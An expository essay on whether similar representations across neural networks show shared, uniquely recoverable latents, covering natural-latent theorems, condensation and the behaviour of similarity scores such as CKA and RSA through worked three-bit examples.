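# Representational Convergence Across Models as Evidence for Uniquely Recoverable Latents

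## The argument from similar networks to shared latents

Representational convergence is the finding that separately trained neural networks come to represent the same inputs in similar ways. In some studies, the similarity increases as the networks become more capable. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), researchers began studying this in the mid-2010s, at first almost entirely in vision networks, and found that different networks' representations of the same thing were often similar but far from identical. They have since compared language models with vision models, models of molecules with one another, and networks with the human brain.

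Some researchers conclude more broadly that the world contains hidden variables that any good predictor will find, so a concept in one mind should be translatable into another. This matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because anyone who wants an AI to care about people or trees has to find where the AI's model of the world represents them.

### Representations, observables and latents

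When a neural network processes an input, each artificial neuron has a numerical activation. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron (often many thousands). This vector is the network's representation of the input. In a brain, the representation is the pattern of activity that a stimulus evokes.

Inside a language model, the vector for "dog" lies fairly close to the vectors for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses". Researchers compare two networks by checking whether relations like these match, because neuron 12 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the other, so the "dog" vectors can't be compared directly. For example, they feed both networks the same list of animals and check whether "cat" is near "dog" in both, and whether "jellyfish" is far from the other animals in both. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI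 researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

A researcher can read a representation directly from a network, whereas latents are a concept from probabilistic modeling. A probabilistic model predicts observables, which are parts of the data, such as patches of an image, a caption, or a batch of coin flips. A latent is an unobserved variable in the model that helps explain or predict the observables.

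The usual example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container at equilibrium. If we mentally divide the gas into chunks that each hold a great many molecules, the detailed states of the chunks are the observables and the temperature is a latent. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a theoretical paper by two alignment researchers, points out that measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the choice of chunk hardly matters. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing more about those in a distant chunk, because chaotic motion has erased any other information the two shared.

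Suppose now that one physicist records the temperature in Celsius, another records it in Fahrenheit, and a third records the average kinetic energy of a molecule. Their numbers differ, but anyone who has one of the three can calculate the other two exactly. The three physicists have the same latent up to relabelling. Two latents Λ and Λ′ are the same in this sense when Λ = f(Λ′) and Λ′ = g(Λ) for some functions f and g. Equivalently, H(Λ | Λ′) = H(Λ′ | Λ) = 0, where the conditional entropy H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after learning B.

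A latent is uniquely recoverable if the distribution of the observables fixes it up to relabelling, so that any two latents meeting the relevant conditions determine each other. The determination must run in both directions. Temperature determines the reading of a gauge that shows only "warm" or "cold", but the temperature can't be recovered from that reading. A variable that contains both the temperature and the position of one particular molecule determines the temperature, but can't be recovered from it.

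### Same predictions, different insides

There is an old reason to doubt that minds must share latents at all. Wentworth and Lorell take it from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: two models can make exactly the same testable predictions while their internal structures have nothing in common. They set the problem up with two Bayesian agents, that is, reasoners who hold probabilities and update them on evidence. Alice has a model Mᴬ with latents Λᴬ, Bob has a model Mᴮ with latents Λᴮ, and the two agree completely about the observables X:

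P[X = x | Mᴬ] = P[X = x | Mᴮ] for every x.

The latents do not appear in this equation, so Alice and Bob can agree on every prediction about X and still have no way to translate one's latents into the other's.

Suppose Alice and Bob are predicting flips of a coin. Alice assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the flips are independent given the bias. Bob has no notion of bias and instead pictures an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Each flip is a draw from the urn, after which the ball goes back in with a new ball of the same marking. After n flips with h heads, both give the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads, so they agree on the probability of every possible sequence. No experiment with the coin can distinguish their models, even though Alice's latent, the bias, never changes,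 while Bob's, the contents of the urn, changes with every flip.

In this case Alice and Bob can still communicate to some extent, because over a long run the share of "heads" balls in Bob's urn approaches the number Alice calls the bias. More generally, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about what they call natural latents gives conditions under which Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell looked for a theorem because translation seems to work much better in practice than Quine's puzzle would suggest. They cite three kinds of observation. First, babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all of its possible meanings before they heard it. Second, today's neural networks appear to contain a great deal of structure that humans can interpret. Third, separately trained networks seem to have much in common. Engineers have had success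 grafting and merging them, and Wentworth and Lorell write that the comparison of vision and language models by Huh and colleagues "suggests" that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. They conclude that convergence of concepts is "the default outcome to at least a large extent", but say that the mathematics to guarantee it has been missing.

These observations motivate the paper but play no part in its proofs. The theorem would hold even if every similarity experiment failed to replicate. Nor would any number of successful experiments show that real networks meet its conditions. Some of the observations are also weaker evidence than others. Humans have nearly identical brains, so their ability to communicate with one another is weak evidence about minds built differently. One early commenter on Wentworth's work noted that, despite this similarity, different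 cultures and academic fields come up with different abstractions.

### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the reasoning from similar networks to shared concepts goes roughly like this:

1. Separately trained systems represent the same inputs in similar ways, even when they differ in architecture or in the data they learned from.
2. The best explanation is structure in the world. The data fix certain latents, and a system that predicts well enough ends up with them.
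3. Human brains also learn to predict this world, and human concepts are for the most part among those latents.
4. So human concepts should be recoverable, up to relabelling, from the internals of a capable AI model.

Step 1 reports measurements, and Step 2 is an inference to the best explanation of them. The strength of that inference depends on how weak the other explanations are. Step 3 is easy to overlook, but someone could accept that two networks share latents because the world fixes them and still doubt that these are the latents people have words for.

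The best-known defence of step 2 is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues that networks are converging and hypothesises that they are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of outside objects. On their project page, Huh and colleagues conjecture that a network trained only on images of the world and one trained only on text about it will arrive at similar representations of the world. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine more flatly that the two kinds of model align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

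Similarity between networks is stronger evidence about the world when the networks had less in common to begin with. If several networks learn from the same dataset and the more capable ones turn out more alike, they may only have become better at picking up the quirks of that dataset. This explanation is much less plausible if they learned from different datasets, and less plausible still if one learned from pictures and another from text. This is why the comparison of vision and language models is so important in this debate.

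### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The conclusion in step 4 is older than the Platonic paper. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, announced a research project on the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries which many kinds of mind, humans included, will learn to use. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but someone who wants to predict the gearbox needs only one number, the angle of rotation. Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts:

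- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system has far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He regarded the first two as empirical. He expected to settle the third largely by proving theorems, with experiments to help choose which theorems to prove. A similarity result is an experiment on the third part, but only for the kinds of architecture compared. It provides little or no evidence about abstractability, since two networks could agree on a representation with thousands of dimensions. It is relevant to human-compatibility only if one side of the comparison comes from humans, such as brain recordings or human labels.

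Evidence for abstractability is not always evidence for human-compatibility. An early test from Wentworth's project, which a commenter summarises beneath Wentworth's announcement, used a randomly wired network of variables with linear relations and Gaussian noise. The information linking two distant regions of 110 variables each had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This result supports abstractability but provides almost no evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a randomly wired network.

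The convergence part is also narrower than it sounds. In his replies to the same post Wentworth denies that every mind will use every natural abstraction: a tribe on an equatorial island that never meets snow will have no concept of it. His claim is that natural abstractions are discrete. There is no second concept arbitrarily close to snow, so if two people both have an intuitive notion in that neighbourhood, they have the same one, and this is how one of them can teach the other the word with a few examples. (Finer distinctions among kinds of snow are allowed.)

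The forum essay *Abstractions Are Not Natural* holds that shared abstractions come almost entirely from similarities among the systems that share them. In a reply, he later said the hypothesis would be false if general-purpose, highly capable systems in the same environment failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed. By that standard, comparing two networks with similar objectives and training data barely tests the hypothesis.

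The survey essay *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* includes a further distinction, due to John Maxwell, between "unique" and "useful" versions of the hypothesis. In the unique version, there is one definitive abstraction for humans and AIs to converge on. In the useful version, there are few enough good abstractions that an AI which learns widely will probably learn the human ones too. An argument for uniquely recoverable latents needs the unique version, but researchers mostly find partial agreement between networks, which is consistent with either.

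Writers on the alignment forums have not always distinguished similar networks from shared latents. One called a single study of vision networks among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The study found that networks of quite different design share a set of dimensions, and that the shared dimensions match human brain scans best, so the comparison at least included human brains as well as networks. Another writer, who admitted to not having followed the research, saw useful support in a comparison of nearly sixty scientific models, which represented small molecules in much the same way despite different training data. But on structures very unlike those in the training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto a representation that held little information, and the researchers concluded that current models do not encode truly universal structure.

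To compare two networks, researchers have to choose a layer in each, a method of comparison and a set of inputs, and any of these choices can change whether the networks appear alike. Christopher Wolfram, who has studied similarity among language models at the University of Chicago, warned in Quanta Magazine that a test on one dataset does not show how the result generalises. Similarity scores also compare representations, while the argument's conclusion is about latents, so the argument needs a further step from similar representations to shared latents.

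Something other than shared latents could have made the networks alike. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the Platonic paper's four authors and thinks they are wrong, objects that the captioned pictures in their test by design carried much the same information in image and text. Kulveit, in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, accepts that networks converge but thinks that similar learners under similar pressures may do so even if the world does not determine what they converge on.

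Temperature is a very favourable case for the argument. Wentworth was always interested in harder ones, because people value things like trees, cars and other people, which are latents in a human model of the world, rather than particular arrangements of particles. In a comment on the survey essay, he put the chance that both the hypothesis holds and the inputs to human values (the things people care about) are natural abstractions at 85% or more, up from about 70% earlier. He was less sure about human values themselves. A network may well have the human concept of a tree, but that leaves open whether it has the human concept of fairness.

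## When two models must share a latent

Alice and Bob, the two Bayesian agents who predict the same coin flips, can agree on every prediction and still use different latents. Wentworth and Lorell worked out which further conditions guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

### Agreement, mediation and redundancy

The setup splits the data that both agents predict into two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant chunks of a gas, two halves of a photograph, or two batches of coin flips. Alice and Bob may disagree about the rest of the world, but they must agree on this split and on the joint distribution of the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition agreement on observables. The other two conditions concern a latent Λ.

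Mediation requires the observables to be independent of one another given the latent:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

Equivalently, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0, where the conditional mutual information I(A; B | C) is the number of bits that A and B still provide about each other once C is known. The approximate version allows I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) to be as large as some small error ε_med. The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another.

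Redundancy requires each observable alone to determine the latent:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for each i,

with ε_red = 0 in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a picture, which a viewer can work out from any one of several small patches of the frame. The colour probably doesn't mediate between the patches, since they also have the lighting in common.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. It contains everything that the observables have in common, and nothing that only one of them reveals.

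### A mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, which may come from different models. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

In the exact case, redundancy means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two quantities are always equal, and equal quantities can be independent only if they are constant. So once Λ is fixed, Λ′ has just one possible value.

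The approximate case needs some bookkeeping. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ splits into two parts:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ).

The first part is at most H(Λ′ | X₁), because extra information can't increase entropy. The second part is what X₁ reveals about Λ′ beyond what Λ reveals. X₂ almost determines Λ′, so X₁ can be informative about Λ′ only by being informative about X₂, or about the little that X₂ leaves open. This gives

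H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Three corollaries follow. Suppose Λ is a natural latent.

- Minimality: Λ is redundant, so every other mediator determines it. No mediator can contain less information than Λ.
- Maximality: Λ is a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable. No redundant variable can contain more.
- Equivalence: if Λ′ is also natural, each determines the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling. In the approximate case, each has low entropy given the other.

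Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent explains all the interaction between X₁ and X₂, as a modeller would normally want, which makes it a mediator. If Alice's latent is natural, then by minimality it is a function of Bob's, and she can be sure of this without knowing anything else about his model. They apply the same reasoning to scientific theories. A physicist whose concepts are natural latents over two parts of the world can expect those concepts to survive in any later theory that predicts the parts equally well and accounts for everything that links the two parts.

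The converse also holds. Suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's for every mediator he might choose. One mediator always available to him is X₁ itself: given X₁, there is nothing left for X₂ to reveal about it. So Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well, and that is redundancy. Among latents that mediate, only the natural ones are sure to translate. (The restriction to mediators matters, because a constant is trivially a function of everything.)

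With n observables, the same trick gives a weaker requirement. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024), a forum post, sets up the argument with two agents modelling the same spreadsheet. The second agent can use all but one of the n columns as its latent, so the first agent's latent must be recoverable from any n − 1 columns, though perhaps not from a single one.

### An example with three bits

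Let a, b and c be independent fair coin flips, recorded as bits, with X₁ = (c, a) and X₂ = (c, b). The observables share c, and each also has a private bit. The table gives the errors, in bits, for five candidate latents.

| Latent Λ | I(X₁; X₂ given Λ) | H(Λ given X₁) | H(Λ given X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c, a) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (a, b, c) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

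Only c has zeros throughout, so c is the natural latent. Suppose Alice uses c and Bob uses (c, a). Both latents mediate, and both agents make perfect predictions. Bob's latent determines Alice's, since its first bit is c. Alice's latent doesn't determine Bob's, because c contains no information about a. If a third agent, Dana, used (c, b), she and Bob would each have a bit that the other couldn't reconstruct, but both could still recover Alice's latent from their own.

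### The coin example

Real cases are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias she considers equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂. The bias mediates between them exactly, so ε_med = 0.

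The median of the first batch is approximately redundant. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second batch usually has the same median, so knowing only the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within roughly 0.03, so only biases between about 0.47 and 0.53 leave much doubt about the median. These make up about 6% of the possible biases, and each contributes up to one bit.

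The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, at 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 of the median's one bit. This bound is loose, since a direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits. The longer inequality above gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits because one of the two redundancy errors is zero here.

The theorem also applies to Bob's urn. The contents of the urn after the first batch mediate between the batches, because the earlier draws affect the later ones only through those contents. His latent must therefore determine the median at least approximately, and it does so exactly, since he can count the balls. Alice's bias and Bob's urn are different kinds of thing, but both determine whether the coin favours heads.

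The translation again runs in only one direction. "Mostly heads" leaves the bias anywhere between one half and one.

### What the theorem does not predict about networks

In the theorem, "determines" means only that some function exists, however complicated, and conditional entropy does not depend on how a system encodes a variable. The theorem therefore does not constrain the geometry of the representations. Suppose Bob's network stores (c, a) as the point (c, 100a). Two inputs are then close in Bob's representation when they have the same a, but close in Alice's when they have the same c. A similarity score based on distances would be very low, even though Bob's representation contains all of Alice's latent.

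The theorem also does not imply that the encoding is linear, or that the shared latent has its own neuron or direction. Bob's network could store the two bits (c ⊕ a, a), where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. This is a relabelling of (c, a), so it still determines c. But no linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations to test for a concept) can read c correctly in all four cases. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the two models share a latent.

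Suppose two networks each apply a reversible transformation to their inputs. We can translate perfectly between their representations by undoing one transformation and applying the other. This works for any data, including data with no natural latent, so successful translation here is no evidence that one exists.

Suppose a trained network predicts X₂ from X₁ as well as X₁ allows. Any layer that all the information must pass through has to keep everything in X₁ that is relevant to X₂, so that layer is a mediator. By minimality, it determines the natural latent, if one exists. But the input layer is also a mediator, so a layer can meet this condition without any learning.

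Wentworth and Lorell suggest, without proof, two reasons a network would use natural latents. The first is limited bandwidth. A system that has to predict some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend to pass on the smallest mediator. In the three-bit example, a network that must predict X₂ from X₁ through a one-bit layer has to send c. The second is robustness. A system that must reach its conclusions whichever input is missing should track the information that every input reveals, which in the example is again c. Both suggestions are plausible, but they depend on how engineers build and train the network. A very wide network with no pressure to compress is under neither constraint.

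### How often natural latents exist

A natural latent over two observables doesn't always exist. An exact one requires functions with f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) every time, and X₁ and X₂ must share nothing beyond this common value. A little noise is enough to break the first requirement. Let X₁ be a fair bit and let X₂ copy it, except that 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces the copy. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), a forum post that connects natural latents with older information theory, calculates that the two still share 0.955 bits of mutual information. But each observable no longer determines the same informative variable with certainty.

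The post compares two measures from the 1970s. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed with certainty from each observable separately. Wyner common information is the least information that a mediator can carry. Mutual information always lies between these two measures, and an exact natural latent exists only when they are equal. For a bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, Gács–Körner common information is 0, mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner common information is 0.873 bits, so a mediator has to carry more information than the bit and its copy share.

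So the practical question is how small the two errors can be together. A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), measures redundancy error more gently, by what one observable still reveals about the latent after the other. For any latent and any distribution, the errors then satisfy

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error, and the last term on the right is the mediation error. Any information the latent carries beyond what the observables share becomes redundancy error. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, if a latent mediates exactly, the larger of its two redundancy errors is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the variables become more alike, but is zero when they are identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error, but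 for nearly identical variables the larger of the mediation and redundancy errors can't go below about a fifth of a bit.

The same half bit appears with dice and coins. If Alice and Bob see long runs of equal length from the same coin, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her sample. This halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which is worth half a bit regardless of the runs' length. Wentworth and Lorell list the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two batches of rolls, which is fair if the error is judged relative to the size of the latent. A batch of 1,000 coin flips carries about 4.4 bits about the bias, and longer runs carry more, but the error remains half a bit. The same error would be serious for a latent of only a bit or two.

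The less strict measure allows latents with some randomness, whereas H(Λ | Xᵢ) can be small only if Λ is close to a deterministic function of each observable. It is an open problem whether every random approximate natural latent has a deterministic counterpart that is nearly as good, and Wentworth and Lorell have offered a $500 bounty for solving it. The sequel claims to settle only the Gaussian case.

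### When predictions agree only approximately

The bound ε_med + 2ε_red covers errors in mediation and redundancy, but not errors in agreement on observables. The theory has a known weakness there, which Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows with a counterexample.

A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. If the channel works, X₂ = X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is independent noise. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns the same probability to it working. In Alice's model, the million-bit message X₁ is a natural latent to within a tiny error. In Bob's model, an empty latent is natural, with a mediation error of about 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, or a billionth of a bit.

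Yet the two agents are close by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions. This is the average evidence per observation for one distribution over the other if the first is true, and it is only about 50 bits in either direction. With longer messages and smaller probabilities, both latents become arbitrarily precise, while the gap between them grows exponentially in the divergence. There can therefore be no bound of the hoped-for form, in which a small divergence guarantees similar latents.

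People disagree about how much this matters. One commenter argued that Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds, and that realistic training sets needn't differ in this way. Another thought that a small piece of evidence sometimes should overturn a whole set of concepts, as when one decisive experiment settles a dispute between two theories. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole but adds that the agents could in principle resolve their differences by experiment (for the channel, one transmission would be enough).

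Trained networks, though, only ever agree approximately, and 50 bits is not much. Two language models whose predictions diverge by a thousandth of a bit per token (a word or piece of a word) are 1,000 bits apart over a million tokens. In practice, networks with nearly equal predictions can also have quite different representations.

Alice and Bob could partly repair this by both using a latent that contains the message if the channel works and the word "broken" if it doesn't. This latent mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is at most one bit, whatever odds an agent gives that the channel works. They would still disagree about which value to expect, but not about what each value implies. In the tiny-mixtures post, Wentworth and Lorell propose another partial repair, which is to build the latent by resampling each observable given all the others. In the channel example, the two agents'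 latents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. In July 2024 they added a proof of a general bound, but it grows with the number of variables, and they call it mediocre.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) starts with a latent that is natural over a weighted mixture of several distributions. If small changes in the weights don't change the latent's errors, it is also approximately natural over each distribution separately. The motivating case was redness, which should be the same concept in a red car and a red marker. The error bound for each distribution is the mixture's error divided by that distribution's weight, so it is useless for a component with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. In Bob's case, dividing his billionth of a bit by 2⁻⁵⁰ gives the full million bits.

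### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, offers another route to a theorem of this kind. Like the work on natural latents, it starts from a few variables on which two agents agree, as *Condensation and relevance* (2026) points out, and derives a correspondence between the agents' concepts. It handles many latents at once, each relevant to only some of the given variables.

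Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Material on differential equations belongs in a notebook tagged with both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because if it were copied into both specialist notebooks, the clerk would fetch it twice whenever a visitor asked about both.

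The three-bit example shows how this singles out c. The two questions are "What is X₁?" and "What is X₂?". If c is in a notebook with both tags, a is in one tagged X₁, and b is in one tagged X₂, a visitor reads two bits to answer either question alone and three to answer both, which is the minimum in each case. If the shared notebook held (c, a), as Bob's latent does, a visitor asking only about X₂ would read three bits instead of two. Without a shared notebook, a visitor asking both questions would read four bits instead of three.

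Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect when it achieves the minimum for every set of questions. He proved that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same variables must approximately correspond. His *Research directions in condensation* (2026) sets out further conditions that determine how neat the correspondence is. If both agents' latents are "well separated", meaning roughly that no two of them bear on nearly the same observables, the latents pair off one to one. If only one agent's latents are well separated, each of them corresponds to a group of the other agent's latents. Without any such condition, each latent of one agent is determined by a small set of the other's.

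That last, looser result may be the realistic one. Eisenstat considers two agents that summarise the same random walk by its position at various moments, but choose different moments. Neither has a latent that exactly matches one of the other's, but a few of one agent's positions together give a good estimate of any one of the other's. Visual scenes raise a similar difficulty. The shape of a tree and the shape of one of its branches affect some of the same things, so the separation condition may fail for them.

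Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Demski traces this to interaction information, a measure of what three variables share, which can be negative. The standard example is two random bits and their exclusive-or. Any two of these three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. Demski also notes that the theory leaves out how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is somewhat artificial. Eisenstat says he would like less artificial examples of data that meet the strong conditions. Condensation therefore makes it more plausible that capable minds share concepts, but like the natural latents theorem, it requires data with the right structure.

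### What an experiment must show

If similar networks are to count as evidence for a natural latent, researchers need to establish three things about them:

1. The systems make the same predictions about the same observables. Similar accuracy isn't enough, since two systems can be right equally often and differ case by case. The tiny-mixtures example also makes it important to test rare situations in which the predictions might come apart.
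2. They discard the same information. Successful translation has to come with evidence that irrelevant details can't be recovered from either system. Otherwise both may simply have kept the whole input.
3. They keep a variable that separate observables each determine and that screens those observables off from one another. For pictures and captions, this means reading the variable from the picture alone and from the caption alone, getting the same answer, and then checking that someone who has this variable gains nothing from the picture in predicting the caption.

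A high similarity score doesn't establish any of these by itself. In the three-bit example, two networks that store (c, a) in the same way would get a perfect score. Only the third test, with X₂ as the second observable, would show that a is specific to X₁ and that c is the part another model would have to share.

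## What similarity scores measure

Researchers who report that two networks represent their inputs similarly usually rely on a single score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues dozens of ways to compute one. Most compare the geometry of two sets of vectors on a finite list of inputs. The theorem about natural latents concerns conditional entropy over a whole distribution, and a similarity score can be high or low whatever that entropy is.

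### From inputs to a number

A comparison starts with a list of n inputs, say 1,000 photographs. The researcher runs every photograph through both networks and records the activations at one layer of each. Each network's activations form a matrix with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron. If the first network has 768 neurons at that layer and the second has 1,024, matrix A is 1,000 × 768 and matrix B is 1,000 × 1,024. Row 5 belongs to the same photograph in both, but the columns don't correspond. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researcher fills row 5 of one matrix from a picture and row 5 of the other from its caption.

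The next step is usually to subtract each column's mean, so that a neuron's average activation doesn't affect the score. The score is a single number computed from the two matrices. In the formulas below, Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) begins with the dot product of every pair of rows, which is large when a network gives two inputs similar activations. This produces an n × n table for each network. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as two long lists of numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who proposed it for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that it can also be written in terms of neurons:

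CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖).

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every column of A and every column of B. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. A common version takes the distance between every pair of rows in A, does the same in B, and checks whether the two networks rank the pairs in the same order:

RSA = Spearman correlation between ‖Aᵢ − Aⱼ‖ and ‖Bᵢ − Bⱼ‖ over all pairs i < j.

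RSA is a family of scores, since researchers can choose which distance and correlation to use. The original version compared two inputs by correlating their activations across neurons, and this correlation can change when the representation is rotated.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the best pair of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it has p correlations, where p is the width of the narrower network. A common summary is the mean square:

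CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud of points to lie as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

d(A, B) = min ‖AQ − B‖ over all rotations and reflections Q.

Linear predictivity, or regression, asks how much of A's variance a linear map from B can reproduce:

R² = 1 − min ‖A − BW‖² / ‖A‖² over all matrices W.

It has a direction, because B may predict A better than A predicts B.

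Neighbour overlap (mKNN) finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both representations and averages the share they have in common. If Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) are the two sets of neighbours of input i,

mKNN = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the neighbours must be the same inputs. The distances to those neighbours can differ.

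Each score ignores some changes to a representation. The table uses Euclidean distances for RSA and mKNN.

| Score | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Any order-preserving change of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | changes | changes |
| RSA | unchanged | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
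| Procrustes distance | unchanged | unchanged only if both matrices are first scaled to the same size | changes | changes |
| Linear predictivity | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged for the predicting network only | changes |
| mKNN | unchanged | unchanged | changes | unchanged |

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity score is useless for wide layers if it ignores invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions and squash others. If both networks have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and their activations have full rank, some linear map turns either activation matrix into the other, so the score is the same whatever the networks have learned. There is a good argument for ignoring such maps, since the network's next layer can undo them by adjusting its weights, so they needn't affect what the network computes. But Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale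 matters in practice, because gradient descent makes progress first along the directions with the most variance, and networks trained from different random starting points have similar high-variance directions.

### CKA on three bits

The three-bit example shows how sensitivity to scale affects a score. The bit c is common to both observables, while a is private to one and b to the other. Each bit is +1 or −1, and each of the eight combinations appears once. Network A stores (p·c, q·a) and network B stores (p·c, q·b), where p scales the shared bit and q scales the private one.

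Over these eight inputs every column has mean zero, and the three bits are uncorrelated. Writing diag(x, y) for the 2 × 2 matrix with x and y on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,

AᵀA = BᵀB = 8 · diag(p², q²) and AᵀB = 8 · diag(p², 0).

So ‖AᵀB‖² = 64p⁴, and ‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖ = 64(p⁴ + q⁴). Dividing gives

CKA = p⁴ / (p⁴ + q⁴).

With p = 1 and q = 3, CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. With p = 3 and q = 1, it is 81/82, or about 0.99. Both networks encode c perfectly in both cases, since the sign of the first neuron gives its value. The only difference is that c accounts for 10% of each network's variance in the first case and 90% in the second. CKA measures how much of the variance the shared variable accounts for, not whether the networks share it.

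The other scores can be calculated on the same eight inputs. Procrustes distance is computed here after scaling both matrices to size 1, so it ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to about 1.41.

| Score | p = 1, q = 3 | p = 3, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| RSA | −0.07 | 0.76 |
| CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes distance | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| mKNN, k = 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

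CCA gives the same score in both columns because it ignores stretching. The score is sensible here, since the networks share one of their two dimensions, but it depends on the number of dimensions and would fall to 1/11 if each network had ten private bits. RSA depends only on which of p and q is larger, because that determines the order of the distances. The neighbour overlap of 0.33 is lower than the 3/7 expected from random neighbours, and the overlap of 1.00 is perfect even though each network contains a bit that the other lacks. With k = 1, the overlap would be zero in both columns, because each input's closest neighbour in A differs from it only in b, while its closest neighbour in B differs from it only in a.

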